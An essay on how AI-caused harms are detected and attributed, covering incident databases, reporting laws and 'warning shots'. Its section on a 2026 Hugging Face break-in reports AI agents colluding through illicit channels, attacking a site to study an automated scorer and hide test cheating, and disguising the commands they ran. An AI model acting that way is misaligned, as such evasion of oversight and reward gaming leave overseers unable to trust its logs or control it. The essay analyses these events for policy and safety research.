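The AI Incident Database (AIID), which Paeth and colleagues edit, relies on volunteers to submit material, mostly news articles. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things for editors to check: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. Editors don't need to know which model was involved, but the source has to establish that AI was involved.

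Suppose a local newspaper had reported the hospital's failed payment run as a software fault. The article would describe a specific event and a real harm, but it wouldn't mention AI, so the case would fail the second check. Editors can't add a record unless a source has linked the case to AI, although they can remove one if the evidence of AI involvement is discredited.

The OECD's monitor applies a similar filter automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on only the events tagged with AI concepts, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". Language models then sort about 1,000 events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The hospital story would have no AI tag, so it would never reach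 the models.

Research that uses these databases is subject to the same filter. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two databases with a third into a collection of 9,001 incidents. They told the language model that screened news events not to treat generic IT failures as AI systems unless, according to the summary, AI was part of how they worked. This rule is sensible for a collection of AI incidents, but it would also exclude the hospital.

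The databases can miss harms that AI caused and also include some that it didn't. If the press links a case to AI, it can be included even when AI's role is doubtful. In November 2026 the monitor classed 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, because the company was outsourcing the work as part of a plan that included more AI. It classed a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years as a hazard.

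The AIID had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Earlier in the year, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, over a third of them hazards. In mid-November the monitor listed about 18,935.

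### What the counts leave out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. These losses compound. If, hypothetically, half the cases that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database. A harm that nobody attributes to AI drops out at the second filter, even if it is well documented.

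The results also depend heavily on who searches for incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, and that almost all of those come from reports in English. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton chose to search its local news. Similar searches in other countries would probably find many more cases.

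Slow harms are especially likely to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that gradual harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. The AIID also classes purely statistical findings as "issues", not incidents. If a study proved that chatbots caused the 14,000 extra dosing accidents in the earlier hypothetical example, the AIID could record an issue, but it would count an accident as an incident only if someone identified that accident individually.

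*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that single incidents may attract less press attention once AI is routine. The number of recorded incidents could then fall while the actual number rises.

Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US financial regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. In these filings, companies had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people share. This isn't very surprising, since the filings exist to inform investors.

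These studies give good reasons to think that the databases miss many harms, but none of them can show how many AI-caused harms nobody has attributed to AI. They either start from cases someone has already listed or offer arguments about which kinds are likely to be missing.

### Reporting duties that depend on knowledge

Companies could know about incidents that never reach the press, and three laws require some companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's main reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. The rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so this duty will probably produce few reports before then.

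| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred | Becoming aware of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same kind of risk | 15 days, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
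| Link to AI | One of four specified kinds of event involving an advanced model | The same | The system led to serious harm, directly or indirectly |

The laws differ in what triggers a report. In the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the deadline runs from "discovering" an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's description of New York's deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says a reasonable belief is enough to require a report. EU law requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table.

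California and New York also share a narrow definition of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned values that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

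SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law requires this harm to come from a single incident. A model whose bad advice killed thousands of people one at a time might never meet that requirement.

The EU's definition is much broader, but it still requires the AI system to have played a part in the harm. On the most natural reading, a provider isn't yet aware of a "serious incident" if it hears of a patient's death but has no reason to suspect its system. The American developers are in the same position. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is slightly less strict than certainty, but the developer still needs facts suggesting that its model was involved.

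A shorter reporting deadline doesn't solve this problem, because the countdown may start late or never. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even if such a minor event had been reportable, a 15-day countdown would have started only on day 72.

A duty to look for harm would catch more of it. The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which could reveal harms that no user has reported. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify a method of analysis. Sidhu and colleagues add that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harms and would have to rely on reports from the people affected. Someone who takes the wrong dose after reading a web page, without knowing that AI wrote it, is unlikely to report an AI incident.

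Outsiders may not be able to link a harm to a reported AI incident either. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, though the state will begin reporting on them in 2027. If a hospital had an unexplained failure on the day a developer reported an incident, the hospital might never learn of the report.

### What medical-device reports leave out

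American rules on medical devices require reports in a broader range of cases. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after it learns of information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This duty covers the whole device, so a manufacturer may have to report harm involving an AI-enabled scanner or monitor even if nobody suspects its software.

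Many of these reports contain too little information about what the software did. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI and found that 148 (34.5%) didn't contain enough information to tell. Even if every other classification was right, the potentially AI-related share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

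The people who file incident reports probably can't tell whether AI caused the problem. A nurse can describe a false alarm or a wrong reading, but can't see whether it came from the trained model, a loose sensor or a changed setting. Broad reporting criteria get the case on file, but someone then has to examine the device and its logs to find out whether AI was the cause.

A case can also be connected to AI years later. In mid-2026, the AIID added a May 2023 incident in which TruDi, an AI-enabled surgical navigation system, allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation.

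### Estimating the cases on neither list

Researchers could use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many AI incidents are missing from existing lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records.

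Take a hypothetical example in which one database lists 200 cases, another lists 150, and 60 cases are on both:

1. The second list contains 60 of the first list's 200 cases, or 30%.
2. If the lists are independent, the second list should also contain about 30% of all cases.
3. Its 150 cases are then 30% of the total, which is 150 / 0.3 = 500.
4. The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different cases, so about 210 are on neither list.

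Real AI databases aren't independent. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a famous case is likely to be in both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the lists were independent and shared only 40 cases, the same calculation would give 750. Failing to notice that two records describe the same event makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

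A more basic limit is that the method misses harms that nobody has connected to AI. Suppose AI caused another 1,000 harms, but everyone blamed them on ordinary software faults. None of these could appear on either list, so the lists would still contain 200 and 150 cases and share 60. The estimate would stay at 500 when the true total was 1,500. Adding a third or fourth database wouldn't help if it also admitted only cases that someone had called AI-related.

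### Asking about AI after ordinary accidents

The alternative is to start with all accidents and check each for AI involvement. Aviation comes close, because investigators look into every fatal airline crash, whatever the suspected cause. That is how they found that MCAS contributed to the Lion Air crash.

Road-safety authorities have gone further in asking directly about automation. In 2021 the US regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact, whether or not anyone thought the system was at fault. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for police crash reports have also included a question about driving automation since 2017. An officer at the roadside may have to rely on the driver's account of whether the system was on, so the vehicle's data is better evidence.

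No public body seems to ask about AI in accidents of every kind. For software failures, the most natural time to ask would be during the review that many companies already carry out after an outage. Reviewers could check whether an AI tool wrote or changed the faulty code, whether an AI agent took any of the actions that led to the outage, and whether a person was following AI advice. They would need to be able to answer "unknown", since a missing log isn't evidence that AI played no part.

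A regulator could investigate a random sample of failures in depth instead of all of them. Suppose it learned of 20,000 serious software failures in a year and examined 400 chosen at random. If 40 of those would not have happened without AI, the best estimate would be 10% of all the failures, or 2,000, with a margin of error of about 600. Unlike capture-recapture, this estimate would include cases that nobody had suspected of involving AI, because the regulator would choose the sample without regard to AI.

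Deciding which 40 to count would be the hard part. Where AI writes most of the code, nearly every failure will involve it, so reviewers would also have to ask what would have happened without it. That takes much longer than ticking a box, and companies may resist if the answer could be used against them in court. Aviation investigators partly avoid this legal risk by keeping their work separate from decisions about blame.

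Even a well-run sample would include only failures that someone had noticed, so it would probably miss an error of a few cents on each patient's bill.

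## Would a serious AI-caused harm be recognised in time to serve as a warning?

A random sample of failures could show, perhaps a year later, roughly how many of them AI had caused. Many people who worry about advanced AI are counting on a faster warning. They expect AI to cause smaller disasters before an irreversible one, and governments to act after seeing one of these. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that some rules that look politically impossible now, such as pauses and mandatory oversight, may become possible to discuss only after a concrete incident. Governments find it easier to respond to a failure that has already happened than to an abstract risk.

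*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares a serious AI-caused harm to a routine blood test. The writer had ignored an unhealthy habit for months, then changed it almost immediately after a bad result. But a blood test measures the problem directly in a known patient, whereas a power cut or a cluster of deaths doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause. The argument therefore depends on people recognising AI's role.

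Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, doubts that a serious AI-caused harm would be recognised in time to serve as a warning. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital reports a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. This is probably too pessimistic for thousands of sudden deaths, because the hospitals would soon discover that they all used the same system, but it is more convincing for a few dozen.

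### What a warning has to achieve

In 2026, supporters of a halt to the development of more powerful AI proposed a framework for judging possible warning shots. An event has to meet eight conditions:

- It is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It happens suddenly, so that people don't get used to it bit by bit.
- It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
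- People perceive AI as the cause, and it is hard to deny that AI progress played a material part.
- It turns people against further AI development, instead of making them want more of it.
- Somebody well placed has a workable policy ready.

The framework leaves the last condition out when it grades particular cases, because that depends little on the event itself.

Attribution here depends on what people believe, and the framework explicitly doesn't require AI to have been responsible. A pandemic that AI helped to start would fail this condition if everyone thought it was natural, and a blackout caused by a fallen tree could meet it if everyone blamed AI. This is a sensible way to predict the political reaction, but it doesn't predict whether the reaction would fix the right problem.

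### A pandemic, a blackout and an armed robot

Everyone would notice a pandemic, but AI's part in it could easily stay hidden. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and nobody has established where the 1918 flu started. A disease that someone had designed might carry no sign of it. Even if investigators found the person responsible, the disease might look the same whether that person had learned how to make it from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

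The remaining evidence would be the AI company's records. Under the current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the company would probably still have an old conversation only if it had classified it as dangerous. But a conversation that got past the safeguards against misuse may well have got past that check too, so records are most likely to be missing in the cases where investigators most need them. The company might also prefer to conceal its role. If the person used an open-weight model, no company would have records.

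The framework's proponents expect AI's part in an attack on infrastructure to be easier to show. They consider it practically certain that the next such attack will involve AI, because attackers already have capable AI tools. The speed of an attack may also point to AI, as the pace of code-writing did when attackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Or the company whose AI was used may recognise the attack from its own records, as Anthropic did in November 2025.

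AI involvement in a serious attack would probably be recognised, but that isn't enough to show that AI made the difference. Without today's AI agents, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, and a 2021 attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the United States. A politician who wanted to play down AI's role could truthfully point to both. If a hostile country was behind the attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that country. AI companies could also argue for using more AI to defend against such attacks.

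If an armed police robot injured people at a demonstration, the public would see at once that a machine was involved. They might blame the police force that sent it or the company that built it, and both might deserve it. The AI developer's part would be less visible, because an advanced AI system could have helped write the robot's software months earlier without running on the robot. A ban on police robots might follow, while the development of more powerful AI continued.

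People may also get used to armed robots gradually. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and the press mostly covers these missions as defence-industry news. Ukraine's military credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30%, which gives other countries a reason to want them.

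### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

The best real test so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after which OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models. It is encouraging in some ways, because the agents left a much fuller written record of their planning than most human attackers do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who helped to investigate the incident independently, counts over 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board in less than a week. Cotra also found that about 1,200 agents had used illicit channels to work together and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

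People also recognised the incident as a warning soon after the companies disclosed what they knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, American lawmakers proposed a bill that would have the Department of Commerce accredit outside auditors, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that the president raised the possibility of further controls, and that over 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for tools to "buy time".

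Politicians have also reacted to AI without any disaster. In May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, largely because they had become so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In September, members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI escaping human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Senators also asked about AI after the November outages, when its involvement was only suspected.

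*Warning shots a theory* concludes that no catastrophe is necessary for leaders to recognise a danger. It points out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the United States responded by building the bomb, and the Soviet Union soon followed, so the example also shows that recognising a danger may start a race.

OpenAI's account of the incident also shows how easily the company could have missed it. Agents began leaving each other messages in an internal software store on May 12, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. The leaders of that response didn't know that the board existed or what it meant. Like the engineers in the hospital case, they could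 repair the fault without understanding its cause. The tests resumed, and agents were communicating again by July 8. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on July 20, ten weeks after the first message and four days after Hugging Face had published its own statement.

A written record may also become less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts Cotra's team studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These were small and fairly obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But Cotra thinks later agents could conceal what they did much better, and isn't sure there will be another warning this clear. This is a personal forecast, but the disguised commands are a good reason to take it seriously.

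People may also get used to such incidents. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the year's incidents "early warning shots" but added that they "aren't that major", according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Both statements are reasonable, and people can easily remember only the one they prefer. The writer Gwern has similarly noted that after a near miss, one person concludes that disaster was close, while another concludes that nothing bad happened and the danger was exaggerated. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control of AI gradually at first, without obvious alarms, in which case there may be no single day on which the warning arrives.

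Even a large disaster that everyone blamed on AI might not change sceptics' minds about the worst risks. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) discusses a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and would raise it only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage. They may have assumed that such a disaster would provoke a strong response and so make a worse disaster less likely. If so, the small change doesn't mean they would oppose new rules.

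### Which disasters led to treaties?

Past disasters give some idea of how much a clear cause matters.

| Event | How clear was the cause? | Did the harm cross borders? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Clear | No | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Strongly suspected | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Clear within days | Yes | Two treaties within five months |
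| COVID-19 pandemic | Still disputed | Yes | Treaty in 2025, without the United States |

Chernobyl is the best example of outsiders tracing a disaster to its source. The Soviet Union tried to conceal the explosion, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected unusual radiation, and Sweden pressed Moscow until it admitted the accident. An AI system's actions don't spread a substance that a foreign laboratory can measure, so outsiders depend much more on the developer for evidence.

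COVID-19 supports the same conclusion. Governments still argue about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and the dispute made the United States and China less willing to cooperate. Negotiators took over three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, and nobody can enforce it directly.

But a clear cause doesn't always lead to a binding international agreement. The Three Mile Island accident led to big reforms in the United States, while other countries mostly studied it and revised their own training and emergency plans. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan. After Chernobyl, governments could use the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had members from both sides of the Cold War and experts ready to draft a treaty, but AI has no equivalent agency.

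Governments didn't need complete proof either. Scientists had warned since 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. It helped that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and had come to support regulation. Most of the preparation for the treaty took place before scientists discovered the hole.

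A few famous cases can't show how much each factor mattered, especially since several factors usually occurred together. But the cases do suggest that a dispute over the cause can slow a response, and that a suspected cause may be enough to prompt one if a solution is ready and the most powerful opponents have changed sides.

### Knowing that AI did it, but not why

People can agree that AI caused a harm and still disagree about what kind of failure it was. That matters because different failures call for different responses:

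- If a person deliberately misused the AI, a government might restrict who can use such systems, or pay for better defences.
- If the AI tried to do what its user wanted and made a mistake, more testing and human checks could help.
- If the AI pursued a goal that nobody intended, its developer may have to change how it trains models, and regulators may want to stop more powerful ones until it does.

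*Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. In that case, people would have correctly identified AI's role, but AI development would speed up. The page also argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. Any warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and might not look much like the larger danger.

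The same kind of dispute followed the Hugging Face attack. Many news outlets described OpenAI's models as going "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function. In her view, the models were pursuing a badly designed score on an assigned task (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Khlaaf was right that the models had an assigned task, and the word "rogue" can suggest that they had invented a purpose of their own. But her explanation looks incomplete in light of later evidence. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and some risked failing their own task to help the group.

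It took much longer to work out the agents' motives than to identify them. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models had gone to extreme lengths to get the solution to a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Cotra also began the investigation believing that the agents wanted to steal the answers. By August 26, the investigators had established that the agents already knew how to get the answers by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide the cheating from it. (OpenAI says its scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so they gained nothing.)

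The change of explanation affects what a developer has to do. If agents are only trying to steal answers, the developer can store the answers more securely, but if they are trying to deceive whoever checks their work, it also has to worry about whether its logs are accurate. The new explanation took 36 days to establish, with OpenAI's cooperation and access to its records.

Outside investigators won't always get that cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which ran the independent investigation with Redwood Research, wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would apply the but-for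 test to the model's training, which can't be done with a victim's logs.

### The cost of a false alarm

Even if perception is all that matters, letting people blame AI for a disaster it didn't cause would be dishonest and could easily backfire. If Congress had passed an emergency law in November because it believed that AI agents had grounded the country's flights, the FAA's later finding that a badly installed router was to blame would have given opponents of regulation an excellent example to use against the next warning, which might be real.

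False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 major technical failures a year, and ten of them are AI-caused in a way that points to a larger danger. If commentators raise the alarm about nine of those ten and about 5% of the other 990, there will be about 50 false alarms. Only about 15% of alarms will be correct, so officials who learned to ignore them would usually be right.

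A real accident can also lead to an excessive response. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but public support for nuclear power fell afterwards. American utilities cancelled many planned reactors, partly because of the accident and partly because of rising costs. Where they built coal plants instead, the air pollution probably killed more people than the accident did. Banning self-driving cars after one fatal crash could likewise increase road deaths if the cars were safer than human drivers.

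The level of certainty required should therefore depend on how disruptive the response would be. Reasonable suspicion is enough to justify preserving an AI company's logs or pausing one experiment for a week, because these steps cause little disruption. A long halt to AI development would need much stronger evidence of a serious danger, though that evidence could come from many small incidents and experiments as well as from one disaster.

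The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes that leaders of American AI companies meet intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, then set out the evidence for and against it, so that they could act on weak signals without treating each one as proof. Such a group might have connected the messages OpenAI's team saw in May with the July outage, but only if someone at OpenAI had thought the messages worth mentioning.
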